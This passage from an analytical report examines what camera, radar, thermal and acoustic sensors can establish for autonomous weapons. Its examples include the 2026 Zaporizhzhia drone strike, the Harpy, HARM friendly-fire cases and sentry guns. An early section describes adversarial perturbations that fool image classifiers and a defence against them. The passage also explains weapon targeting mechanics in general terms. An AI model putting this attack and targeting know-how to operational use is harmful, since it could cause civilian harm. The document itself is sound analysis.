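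A third method is to calculate changes to the image that push a neural network towards the wrong label but are often too small for a person to notice. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this on 500 MSTAR images. Their classifier labelled 90% of the originals correctly but almost none of the most strongly altered versions. Alterations that imitate the physics of radar echoes cut accuracy to about 30%.

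The same paper describes a defence in which a second network takes the suspect image and generates ten plausible views of the same object from other angles. The classifier labels each view, and the most common label is used. With this defence, accuracy recovered to about 94% against the general alterations and 86% against the worst version of one kind of physical alteration. The defence works because an alteration that fools the classifier in one view rarely fools it in the others. These results apply only to the attacks that the team tried, because an opponent who knew of the defence could design alterations to defeat it.

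In the laboratory, the researchers edited the image directly. An enemy in the field would normally have to change the object or its surroundings, which is harder to do precisely. The near-total failure therefore shows how fragile such networks can be, but it doesn't predict how often a weapon would fail. It also shows that average accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to performance against someone trying to cause mistakes.

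### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The fullest account is an August report in the New York Times, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drone was a Molniya, which is mass-produced and looks like a large model aeroplane. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. On its approach it hit a wall and exploded.

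Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone had failed to clear a block of flats and that people were sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Kramer's sources were Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They concluded that the drone had no pilot and that, once it was near the petrol station, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. If so, it was an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, even though people had chosen the station.

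Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of the same report, cites the regional military governor, the commander of the city's air defences and a crew on duty that day for the claim that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers inside them, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the memory was not encrypted, so they could read the stored pictures of terrain and the code that listed the types of object the software was trained to attack.

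Radio silence and a missing antenna suggest that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone on a fixed, pre-programmed route would look the same. Antena 3's version acknowledges this and answers that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. But the chip also compared the camera's view with the stored terrain pictures to keep the drone on course, which a drone could do without selecting a target. The list of target types in the code is therefore the strongest evidence, though the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it.

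It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed the reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says these came from earlier attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the photographs do not show what the software did.

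Most later coverage repeats this one investigation, so it adds little independent confirmation, and some of it omits the investigation's caution. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, states the conclusion as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* says more carefully that the drone "appeared" to have relied solely on artificial intelligence to reach its final target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. On the published evidence, the drone probably flew without a pilot and carried target-recognition software. The claim that it was heading for the propane tanks in particular is an inference from what the software could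 recognise and where the operators had sent it.

The deaths followed from a navigation error, so they do not show that recognition failed, even if every part of the Ukrainian account is right. The drone hit a building on its way to the target, and a drone with a fixed aim point might have done the same. Nobody has published evidence that its software had matched anything by then, so the case can't be used to judge how reliably it recognises propane tanks. A pilot watching the video might have steered round the building, or seen the people and turned away, but that would have been a benefit of human control, not of better recognition.

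If the drone had cleared the building and struck a propane tank, the software would have matched the shape correctly, but the match would not have shown whether the tank was a military objective. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* quotes a defence expert, Kevliuk, who says Ukrainian troops rely "heavily" on the country's network of petrol stations behind the front. One station might supply an army unit while another serves only commuters, and their tanks could look identical. Whether military use makes a particular station a lawful target depends on the law and on facts about that use, neither of which can be determined from a picture of a tank.

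People, not the software, decided to attack a petrol station. They programmed the destination and chose which objects the software should learn to recognise. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. Kramer reports that nobody knows why Russia chose these targets. If the Ukrainians have read the code correctly, the makers built the software to do what they wanted, and the legal problem began with them.

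Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have responded by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition, and by putting up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, Tom's Hardware reports. The Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* says the sheets should stop the software from recognising the tank's shape. None of these reports gives results, so we do not know whether the sheeting works. The attackers could also retrain their software on pictures of covered tanks. Simulated scenes are easy to change, and Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that the drone's software had trained "in virtual reality".

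### Other image-guided drones in Ukraine

Most image guidance in this war only keeps a drone pointed at a target that a pilot has already picked on a screen. The software takes over for the last part of the flight, when the radio link often fails. Meduza reports that armies had until now used machine vision on a large scale only for this final stage. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes Ukraine's own drones as partially autonomous, with human oversight still critical in decisions to engage.

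Russia seems to be moving beyond that. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. It also reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U that October, a smaller drone that it says identifies and selects targets independently. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes the V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. This makes it less dependent on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams.

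Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin computer to the V2U, the Molniya, an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. The computer alone does not establish how autonomous a weapon is. According to Antena 3's version of the New York Times report, some of the V2U tests involved only last-stage guidance, with a person selecting the target. Claims that a whole family of drones is autonomous therefore need evidence about the software in each version.

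Ukraine has run tests too. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the episode as unconfirmed. If the account is right, recognition had little to do with whether the strikes were lawful. When drones are instructed to attack everything, protecting people who should not be attacked depends almost entirely on where and when the drones are sent.

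More recently, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until this summer, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said the drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Like the Russian tests, this one targeted fuel storage, and the only public account of its results comes from the side that ran it.

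The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns whose software detects people and tracks them as they move. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the company's head says the guns have no automatic shooting option because of concerns about friendly fire. DevDroid could enable one, but first wants more experience and more feedback from ground forces to learn when it would be safe. The software can find a person, but a soldier's outline does not reliably show which army the soldier belongs to.

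## What can a radar signal establish?

A radar's transmissions can show that an air-defence radar of a known type is operating, which is better evidence of a military target than an outline in a picture. They do not show whose radar it is or what is beside it. Anti-radiation weapons detect these transmissions and fly towards their source. Missile-defence guns instead send out radar pulses and use the echoes to calculate how an object is moving. The resulting track can identify an incoming shell very reliably, but it distinguishes missiles from aircraft much less reliably because the two can fly in similar ways.

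### Identifying a radar from its pulses

A distant receiver can pick up pulses from an air-defence radar. It finds their carrier frequency, the number of times the wave oscillates each second, by splitting the signal into narrow frequency channels. It also measures the length of each pulse and the interval between the starts of successive pulses. Pulses from many radars arrive mixed together, so software has to sort them by frequency and direction before it can calculate an interval. If it puts two radars' pulses in the same group, the interval will be wrong.

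These measurements are informative because a radar's purpose limits what it can transmit. In a simple radar, each echo has to return before the next pulse leaves. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in 1,000 microseconds, so an interval of that length suits a radar that looks for aircraft up to 150 kilometres away, since the pulse has to go out and back. A radar that guides missiles over a short distance can use a much shorter interval. But radars with the same purpose tend to have similar pulses, so an airport's radar may resemble an air-defence battery's because both look for distant aircraft.

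The software compares the measurements with a library of known emitters. Each entry covers a range of values, because operators can change a radar's settings and no receiver measures perfectly. Here is an invented library with two entries, followed by a harbour radar that nobody has added to it:

| Emitter | Carrier frequency (gigahertz) | Pulse length (microseconds) | Interval (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
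| Missile battery's search radar | 2.85–3.10 | 0.8–2.5 | 700–1,200 |
| Airport radar | 2.70–2.90 | 0.9–1.2 | 850–1,250 |
| Harbour radar (not in the library) | 3.05 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

A signal at 2.88 gigahertz, with pulses of 1.0 microsecond every 1,000 microseconds, fits the entries for both battery radars and airport radars. A more precise receiver would not tell them apart, because both types transmit such pulses. If the area contains two battery radars and six airport radars, and each radar is equally likely to produce this signal, the chance that it comes from a battery is 25%.

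The harbour radar causes a worse problem than the ambiguous signal because the software misidentifies it without any sign of error. Its signal fits the battery's entry on all three measures and lies outside the airport's frequency range, so the software finds only one match, the battery. If the harbour radar transmitted at 3.30 gigahertz instead, it would match neither entry, and the outcome would depend on what the weapon does with unknown signals.

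### How the Harpy works

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, date the start of its development to the 1980s and list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. They put its range at 200 kilometres and its endurance at nine hours.

Sari (2026) draws on the manufacturer's description to explain how the Harpy attacks in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Before launch, the crew program it to fly to a set area. It circles there, searching for radar signals, and compares each one with a stored database of hostile air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives on the source and destroys it. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack and, according to Watts and Bode, goes back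 to circling.

The crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is, a feature that IAI advertises. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, and armies use it for attack. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous" and claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but gives no figures for launches, hits or mistakes.

Sources differ on whether the Harpy's database lists friendly or hostile radars, which affects how it treats unknown signals. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, wrote that the Harpy checks whether a radar is friendly and attacks if it is not. By that rule, it would attack the harbour radar at 3.30 gigahertz because nobody had listed it as friendly. If the database lists hostile radars, as Sari describes, the Harpy would leave that radar alone. Sari's version is more likely to be right, since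 it follows the manufacturer's account, and Watts and Bode also describe a search for frequencies that people specified beforehand. A list of hostile radars would still not protect the harbour radar at 3.05 gigahertz, because its signal looks like a battery's.

### Why the match is strong, and what it leaves out

Sari argues that the Harpy has an easier task than weapons that recognise shapes, because it identifies a radar by its transmissions, the feature that defines the category. An air-defence radar has to transmit to do its military work, and its transmissions show that it is doing that work now. The argument is most convincing for radars that guide missiles, since civilians have no use for them. It is weaker for search radars, which can resemble those at airports and harbours.

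Sari calls the defining feature "the hostile emission", but the pulses indicate a type of radar, not who operates it. People add the judgement that only the enemy operates that type in the area, which can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Russia and Ukraine both entered the war in 2022 with Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so a library entry for an S-300 radar could match either side's equipment. Finer measurements can sometimes distinguish individual transmitters of the same type, but somebody still has to find out who is operating each one.

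The signal also contains nothing about the radar's surroundings. Sharkey objected in 2012 that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. If a missile battery's radar were on a school roof, the Harpy would recognise it correctly but have no indication that there might be children underneath. The crew may have checked the area before launch, but the Harpy can fly for nine hours, which leaves plenty of time for people and vehicles to move.

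A camera can supply some of the missing information. IAI (2019) announced a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, that combines a radar-seeking receiver with a camera. Watts and Bode report that the receiver can point the camera at a suspected radar so that an operator can inspect it and approve the attack. They also cite a report that the Mini Harpy can attack transmitting radars without that approval. The user therefore decides whether anyone inspects the target before an attack.

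### When anti-radiation missiles went wrong

Public evidence about mistakes comes mainly from the HARM, an American air-launched missile that homes on radar transmissions, as the Harpy does. A pilot normally fires it at a particular radar, so in that use it is not an autonomous weapon, but its failures show what can go wrong with this method of homing.

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The missile damaged the battery's radar but caused no American casualties. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried a US Central Command statement that the radar had locked on to the jet. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the weapons-testing expert Philip Coyle suggested that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi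 one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that the Air Force insisted the pilot did not know the target was a Patriot.

The missile had homed on the kind of target it was built to destroy, a working air-defence radar that was tracking an aircraft, but the radar belonged to friendly forces. The human pilot did not recognise this in time. Central Command said it would look for changes in procedure, but its statement did not explain whether the F-16's equipment had mislabelled the signal or the pilot had fired before identifying it. The case shows that a strike can go wrong because no one has established whose radar it is, but one case can't establish how often emitter libraries are wrong.

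The failure in Bulgaria came after launch. On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* quotes NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, as saying that a pilot had fired in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to the aircraft. The radar then switched off and the missile strayed across the border. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reports that the house was empty, and that some analysts suspected the Yugoslavs of deliberately provoking the shot near the border, though they were speculating.

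According to NATO, the pilot had identified the radar correctly. But the missile relied on the radar's signal for guidance, and when the signal stopped, the fast-moving missile was already in flight and had to land somewhere. The Harpy can break off its attack and circle, which addresses this problem at least until its fuel runs low. Watts and Bode write that crews can program a newer version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or crash in a chosen area if it does not find its first target. How safe this is depends on how well the crew chose the second target or the area. Breaking off does not protect a friendly or civilian radar that keeps transmitting.

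The missile that hit Sofia was not the only stray. A British minister told Parliament in June 1999 that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the campaign began and that NATO had admitted five were its own (Hansard, 1999). None had injured anyone. NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs during the campaign, so even if all five were HARMs, fewer than 1% landed in Bulgaria. That figure leaves out any that went astray elsewhere, so it is not an error rate.

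Missed targets were much more common than these accidents. By the final week, NATO could confirm the destruction of only three of Yugoslavia's roughly 25 mobile SA-6 missile batteries, whose crews kept moving and used their radars selectively. When a radar is silent, an anti-radiation weapon has no signal to match. But a silent radar also cannot guide a missile, so HARMs could protect aircraft by keeping radars silent without destroying them. The detection probability of a weapon like the Harpy therefore depends heavily on the enemy's behaviour, and a test against radars that transmit all the time would overstate it.

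### What the weapon's own radar can measure

Incoming shells and most missiles do not emit radar signals, so a defensive gun has to detect them with its own radar. The delay before an echo returns gives the object's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing and its angle above the horizon. The computer calculates the object's height from the distance and that angle. For example, an object 10 kilometres away and 3 degrees above the horizon is about 520 metres higher than the radar.

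Motion towards the radar also raises the frequency of the echo, which is the Doppler effect. For an object approaching at speed v, a radar of frequency f measures a shift of 2vf/c, where c is the speed of light. At 10 gigahertz, an object approaching at 300 metres per second shifts the echo by 20 kilohertz. The shift gives only the speed along the line to the radar, so an aircraft flying at right angles to that line produces almost no shift. The computer gets the full speed and heading by joining successive positions into a track.

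The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used on its ships since 1980, bases its decisions on such tracks. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates threats, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. A gun of this kind evaluates a threat by projecting the track forward and checking whether the object is closing on the ship fast enough and on a path that could hit it. There is little time for other checks, because an object first detected 5 kilometres away and approaching at 300 metres per second arrives in about 17 seconds.

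### Why this works for shells and missiles

A shell is the easiest object to recognise because nothing propels it once it has left the gun. Suppose a radar measures a shell's height at one-second intervals as 1,000 metres, 1,045.1 metres and 1,080.4 metres. The shell climbed 45.1 metres in the first second and 35.3 in the next, so its climb slowed by 9.8 metres per second, which is the effect of gravity. An aircraft in steady flight doesn't slow in this way because its wings hold it up. Air resistance also affects a real shell, but a computer can allow for this and, with enough measurements, estimate where the shell came from and where it will land.

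The track also settles more about a shell than a radar's pulses do about an air-defence battery, because the defender need not know who fired the shell. Even a friendly shell is worth stopping if it is about to land on a camp. A shell carries nobody, and its identity is hardly in doubt because no civilian object flies like one. The defender still has to consider where the debris and the gun's own rounds will fall, and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way.

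According to an army report on the 2003 invasion, the Patriot missile defence system destroyed every Iraqi missile it engaged. The report did not fully account for several other Iraqi missiles that Patriot never targeted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. The success rate against engaged missiles does not measure how often Patriot failed to engage a missile or mistook an aircraft for one.

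### Aircraft that fly like missiles

Many missiles have engines and wings and do not follow a shell's arc. Suppose a battery classifies a target as an anti-radiation missile if it flies faster than 200 metres per second, is losing height and is heading almost straight for the battery. A friendly jet descending at 230 metres per second towards an airfield just behind the battery would meet all three conditions. Raising the minimum speed to 400 metres per second would exclude the jet, but it would also exclude slower missiles.

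In March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot's crew shot it down, killing both airmen. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the British defence ministry's report named the system's classification criteria among the key factors, along with a suspected power failure in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to that equipment failure. The two explanations are compatible, because the identification failure would have mattered less if the classification criteria had excluded the jet.

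The equipment was a transponder, a radio that replies to radar signals. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the radar sends an interrogation signal and the transponder replies with a code that indicates whose aircraft it is. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe, a misleading name because it can identify only friends. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the aircraft could be an enemy, a civilian aircraft without the military code, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

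An aircraft's failure to reply to an identification signal can be poor evidence that it is an enemy, even when transponders are very reliable. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft and one enemy aircraft are flying, and 98% of the friendly transponders work. On average, four friendly aircraft will fail to reply, along with the enemy, so four out of five silent aircraft will be friendly. If 99.5% of the transponders worked, one friendly aircraft would be silent on average, and a silent aircraft would still be as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

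An airliner's transponder sends controllers an unencrypted code and usually the aircraft's altitude. An enemy aircraft could carry the same equipment, so the reply does not prove that the aircraft is civilian. It is still useful evidence when it is consistent with the aircraft's route and the airline timetable, if the people receiving it match it to the right aircraft. Iran Air Flight 655 was sending a civilian code when a US warship shot it down in 1988.

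## What can heat and sound establish?

A thermal camera can show that something warm is there in the dark and, from close enough, whether it is a person or a tank. Microphones can detect a gunshot and roughly locate it. Neither sensor needs to transmit, and both can find people, whom radar-seeking weapons like the Harpy cannot detect. But heat and sound do not show which side a person is on or why they fired.

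### What a thermal camera measures

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and more of it as it warms. Thermal cameras form a picture from this radiation, so they need no daylight or moonlight. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) explain in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* that these cameras work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres because air lets those bands through well. Objects also reflect infrared from their surroundings, so the picture depends partly on how reflective their surfaces are.

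The total radiation a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If a person's skin and clothing average 30°C and the ground is at 10°C, each square metre of the person gives off about 31% more radiation than a square metre of ground. If the ground is at 28°C, the difference is less than 3%. The camera has to pick out that difference despite noise in the picture. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Thermal-imaging technology turns night into day for U.S. warfighters* attributes this noise to random variations in the thermal infrared given off by the ground, the air and the camera itself.

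A vehicle that has been running stands out in a thermal image because burning fuel and moving parts heat it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show a tank that is distinct from the background because its engine and road wheels are hot after a drive. Once the tank has cooled, the operator has to turn up the camera's gain to see it, which also amplifies the noise. If the canvas on an army lorry is at air temperature, only the engine, exhaust and wheels show up. The warm outline can therefore differ from the vehicle's real outline, and it changes as the vehicle heats and cools. A hot engine is good evidence that somebody drove the vehicle recently, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is military, since a bus engine gets hot too.

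### When the contrast disappears

*Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) defines the signal in a thermal image as the target's temperature minus that of its immediate background. When the two temperatures are equal, there is no signal, however good the camera is.

Metal heats and cools faster than soil and plants, so a parked lorry is usually colder than its surroundings at night and hotter in sunshine. It regularly matches their temperature for a time in the morning and evening. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield Weather Effects* calls this thermal crossover and says it may last a few seconds in bright sun but several minutes under cloud.

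How long a thermal camera fails to distinguish a lorry from the ground depends on how fast the difference between their temperatures changes. Suppose the camera needs a difference of at least 0.1°C. If sunshine warms the lorry by 1°C a minute more than the ground, the lorry goes from 0.1°C colder than the ground to 0.1°C warmer in 12 seconds. Under thick cloud, the lorry might warm by only 0.05°C a minute more than the ground, and the same change would take four minutes.

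A running engine keeps a vehicle visible in thermal images, and rain can help by cooling everything except the engine compartment and exhaust. Wind generally reduces contrast because it brings the target and background closer to air temperature. People also produce their own heat, but the surface temperature of their skin and clothes changes with the weather, so a person can be hard to distinguish from a road that has been in the sun all day. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MQCODet*, describe the same problem with drones, whose thermal images of tiny pedestrians become unreliable in parts of the scene with high background radiation.

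A thermal camera's probability of detecting a target varies with conditions, so a test on a cold night is weak evidence of how well the camera will work on a warm evening in the same place.

### How close must the camera be?

In 1958 John Johnson, at a US Army laboratory in Virginia, worked out how much detail people need in an image to make out a target. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Johnson moved a target to the distance at which trained observers could only just detect it. He then showed them a pattern of bars with the same contrast as the target and made the bars finer until the observers could no longer tell them apart. The number of these line pairs (a dark bar and a light one) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension was the detail needed for detection. Johnson repeated this for harder tasks, using eight kinds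 of military equipment and a standing soldier.

The averages came to about 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. Engineers still use these Johnson criteria for rough estimates. Suppose each pixel of a camera covers 0.1 milliradian, which is 10 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre. A line pair takes at least two pixels, so at a distance of R metres it covers 0.0002R metres. For a person the dimension that counts is width, say half a metre. The number of line pairs across the person is then 0.5 / 0.0002R, or 2,500 / R. Setting this equal to each criterion gives the distance:

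| Task | Average line pairs | Distance | Line pairs for the standing soldier | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2,500 m | 1.5 | 1,670 m |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 625 m | 3.8 | 660 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 390 m | 8.0 | 310 m |

At 625 metres the person is only eight pixels wide. These distances are also approximate. Johnson and a colleague wrote in 1974 that the values are averages at which observers succeed about half the time. They also cut the figure for recognition to 3.0, which would raise the distance in the example to 830 metres. Ratches and colleagues report that predictions for early thermal cameras came within about 20% of the distances soldiers achieved in the field, but many specialists thought them too optimistic when contrast was poor. By 2004 Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, at the same army's night-vision laboratory, were calling the predictions "fundamentally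 flawed" for many modern cameras. Johnson's method rates a camera only by the finest pattern it can show, not by how clearly it shows coarser ones.

The criteria also describe human observers. The camera manufacturer Axis warns in a guide to thermal cameras that image-analysis software may need more pixels than such rules of thumb suggest.

### What "identified" means

Johnson did not define the terms in that table, but Donohue gives the definitions that another specialist, Lucien Biberman, supplied later. Detection means that an object is present. Recognition gives its class, such as "truck" or "man". Identification describes it to the limit of the observer's knowledge, as a "pickup truck" or "policeman". Identification in this sense establishes what type of person or object the picture shows, but not whether the law allows an attack.

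Even specialists have blurred the distinction between an object's type and its owner. Donohue quotes an Air Force definition of identification whose examples are a motel, a pickup truck and "an enemy tank". The first two are types of object, but "enemy" describes who owns the tank. Observers can sometimes infer the owner from the type. Ratches and colleagues give the example of telling an Iraqi-owned T-72 from an Egyptian-owned M60, which is fairly easy because the Soviet-designed tank looks different from the American one. That inference fails when both armies use the same equipment, as with the S-300 in Ukraine.

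The gap is wider for people. The National Research Council's *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013) says that the leader of a small American unit must be able to tell "armed men or civilians" apart at up to 900 metres. In the example above, a person at that distance is only 2.8 line pairs wide, too few for recognition by Johnson's original figure. A rifle is even harder to make out. If its body is 5 centimetres deep, the camera gets one line pair across it only within 250 metres, although a barrel hot from firing might show up as a bright spot from farther away. A better lens would extend all these distances, but the distinction itself would still be flawed, because farmers, shepherds and police officers can be both armed and civilian.

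### How accurate the software is now

Software has become good at finding people in thermal images. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) used a public set of thermal images that drones took from 60 to 130 metres up. Their detector reached an average precision of about 94%, even though a person filled less than a thousandth of the image on average.

That is impressive, though the people were easier to see than their share of the picture suggests. The typical person was 12 pixels wide, or six line pairs, which would be enough for most human observers on Johnson's figures. The smallest were about four pixels wide. Zhang and Su write that at that size, warm pavement and heat left by vehicles strongly resemble a pedestrian.

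Pasting the same people onto different backgrounds also changed the detector's confidence. The detector had learned to use the surroundings as evidence, which often helps, since people tend to walk on pavements. But an operator who sees 80% confidence would not know how much of it came from the surroundings rather than the person.

The standard public test for military vehicles is a US Army collection of thermal videos from the desert. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a T-72 tank, an armoured personnel carrier, an SUV and a pickup truck at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. They tested it at the same distances and then at 3 kilometres, with equal numbers of images of each vehicle.

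| Vehicle | Average precision, 1–2.5 km | Average precision, 3 km | Reports that were right, 3 km | Vehicles found, 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 99.7% | 62.2% | 70% | 62% |
| SUV | 99.4% | 39.3% | 56% | 37% |
| Pickup truck | 99.5% | 16.3% | 28% | 44% |
| All four vehicles | 99.6% | 37.7% | 51% | 44% |

At 3 kilometres, three in ten "tank" reports were wrong. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank did best because it is bigger and hotter than the civilian vehicles. As with the missile launchers, a larger share of these reports could be wrong where other vehicles greatly outnumber tanks.

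The loss of detail cannot explain most of the drop. A vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only a sixth smaller than it does at 2.5 kilometres, so a human observer would lose only a sixth of the line pairs. More likely, the software had learned the particular scenes in its training videos. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the collection, which dates from 2006, has similar, unmoving backgrounds and almost identical successive frames. The collection has one short video of each vehicle at each distance by day and another by night, so when Safdar and colleagues tested at a familiar distance, their test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. The 99.6% shows that the software can recognise a vehicle in footage almost identical to what it was trained on. The 37.7% is a more useful guide for an army sending a weapon somewhere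 new, although training on more distances and landscapes would probably raise it.

### Sentry guns

Sentry guns are the clearest example of weapons that search for people. They are fixed in place, usually on a border, and monitor the ground in front of them with thermal and ordinary cameras.

Samsung Techwin developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Jean Kumagai reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that the company thought a human should make the final decision to shoot, but that the gun also had an automatic mode. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, makes the Super aEgis II. The company's engineers told the BBC's Simon Parkin in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they worried that it might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun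 and then give permission to fire.

Boulanin (2016) reports in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* that some experts use the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that can move between needing a person's input and working alone. The same gun can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in another, so a photograph of it on a border does not show which mode it is in.

The argument for such a gun is that nobody should be walking through the zone. The camera only has to detect a person, because the people who closed the zone have already judged that anyone in it is hostile. This division of work, which is the same as in a fenced minefield, makes recognition much easier. In a 2019 policy note on targeting people, Article 36 objects that this arrangement reverses the burden of proof, because people in the zone have to show that they are not targets, when the law requires the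 attacker to establish that they are.

People sometimes enter such zones for peaceful reasons. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean guard post to defect. In a thermal image the soldier would have looked like a raider, since both would appear as a warm, upright figure coming from the north, in a North Korean uniform if the camera could show it. Body heat also would not show whether a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

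### Sensor-fused munitions

A sensor-fused munition is a shell or bomb that releases one or more small warheads above a group of vehicles. Each warhead scans the ground as it falls, typically with an infrared sensor and often also with radar or a laser, and fires at a vehicle that fits its target profile. Some of the designs are decades old, but these munitions are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition because the crew chooses only the area, and the sensor readings determine which vehicle is attacked.

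SADARM, an American artillery shell, searched in a circle at a fixed angle, and the circle shrank as the warhead came down. According to the U.S. Army manual, low cloud drastically reduces the area and time for the search. If the sensor looks 30 degrees from vertical, its circle has a radius of 87 metres at a height of 150 metres but only 43 metres at a height of 75, so starting the search at half the height leaves a quarter of the area.

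A small search area can also protect civilians. A shell arrives within a minute or two of firing and its warheads search for only seconds, while the Harpy can search for nine hours. If the crew has good evidence that the only vehicles in a field are enemy tanks, that evidence is still current when the warhead fires. The sensors then only have to find a vehicle, because people have already identified the vehicles there.

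Heat can separate a running engine from a cold rock, and a second sensor can help reject a bonfire. On a road with mixed traffic, the sensors would have to do much more, because a bus is also large, metallic and hot. The National Research Council raises a similar concern that, in places with dense traffic, false alarms are a bigger problem for infrared sensors used to detect incoming rockets and shells than for radar.

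The law on cluster weapons does not fill this gap. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small explosives, but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. These conditions greatly reduce the number of unexploded bomblets left on the ground, but they do not require the sensor to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

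### Finding the direction of a sound

Sound covers about 343 metres a second in air at 20°C, which is slow enough for a computer to time it between two microphones. A sound from straight ahead reaches both at once. A sound from one side has farther to go to reach the second microphone, and the extra distance is the spacing between the microphones multiplied by the sine of the angle:

delay = spacing × sin(angle) / speed of sound

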